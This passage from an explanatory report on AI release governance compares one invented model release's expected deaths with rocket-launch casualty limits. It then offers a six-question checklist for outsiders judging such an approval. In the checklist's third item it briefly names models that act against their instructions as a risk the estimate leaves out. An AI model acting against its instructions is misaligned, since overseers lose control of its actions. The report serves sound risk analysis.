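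Using existing models as the baseline would also let the permitted risk rise gradually, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against relying on that comparison alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk. The limit should be a number of deaths rather than a percentage increase because, as *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* points out, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

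The five estimates are also likely to be wrong in the same direction, because the same staff used the same method on similar models. If the pessimistic figure is right for one release, it is probably right for all five, and the total could reach 54 expected deaths a year.

### Comparison with a rocket launch

The central estimate of 0.9 is 9,000 times the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties for a commercial rocket launch. The units do not match exactly, for two reasons:

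- The launch limit counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Adding injuries to the estimate for the AI release would widen the gap.
- The launch limit covers one flight, while the estimate covers a year of use by people around the world.

The Range Commanders Council has a limit in units closer to those used for the AI release. It recommends that ranges managing their risk by the year, and counting deaths separately, allow no more than 0.001 expected public deaths annually. The AI release exceeds that by a factor of 900. Because the limit covers everything a range does in a year, the fairer comparison is with the company's five releases together, which exceed it by a factor of 4,500.

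These ratios show how loose the invented limits are. The release manager could accept almost 10,000 times as much expected harm in one decision as a launch company may impose without a waiver. A real company that chose similar limits would have to explain why. The release may still be acceptable. Spread over 8 billion people, 0.9 expected deaths a year is an average annual risk of about 1 in 9 billion per person, and the model may do far more good than a rocket.

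### A checklist for judging the approval

Someone outside the company could ask these six questions about an approval like this one.

1. Who wrote the estimate? After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. A similar gap between the people who tested a model and the people who want to sell it is a warning sign. So is a file that contains no objections, or objections without replies. Under the launch rules in the eCFR, a company must have a safety official with direct access to the person who gives final approval, and that person must ensure that the company addresses all the official's concerns.

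2. Which percentile did the company use? A bad sign is a single number with no indication of whether it is a median, an average or a high percentile. Another is a change of method since the last release that happens to keep the decision at a lower level. The reader should ask for all three figures and check whether they lead to the same approver.

3. What did the estimate leave out? The invented estimate omits accidents, models that act against their instructions, and attacks on anything other than hospitals. It also omits attacks that defenders might prevent by using the model. Anterola and colleagues left out this last benefit too, but they said so and tested how much it mattered. Their estimate of $67.9 billion in added annual harm would fall to $30.7 billion if AI-assisted defence offset three-quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing. A company has failed this test if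 it lists no omissions, or if the first serious incident follows a pathway that nobody considered.

4. Who gains? Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list seven questions that Hermansson and Hansson devised for judging how a decision distributes risk. One is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure, and another is whether some of those exposed cannot take part in the decision or even learn of it. The release manager fails the first if their bonus depends on the launch date. The hospital patients are in the position the second describes, so the file should name someone who spoke for them.

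5. What benefit did the company claim? The file should separate lives the model may save from revenue or a lead over competitors, because not every benefit can justify a risk of death. The company has probably exaggerated the need for a public release if it could get most of the claimed benefit by giving the model only to vetted hospitals. Failure would also show a year later, if the company had counted the attacks but nobody had checked whether the benefit arrived.

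6. What would reverse the decision? "We will monitor the situation" is not an answer. The company could promise to withdraw the model if it finds more than 800 extra attempts on hospitals in a year, twice the number it predicted. Waiting for deaths would be a poor test. Even if the estimate of 0.8 were exactly right, there would be about a 45 percent chance of no deaths from pathway A in the first year, assuming the deaths were independent. For pathway B, the company would need a warning that comes before any attack, such as a trial in which novices complete a dangerous step only with the model's help. Failure would show if the company met one of these conditions and carried on, or if the condition disappeared from its policy. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes a framework that had defined a notably more capable model partly by a fourfold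 increase in effective computing power. A later version dropped that condition, and the study found no explanation from the developer.
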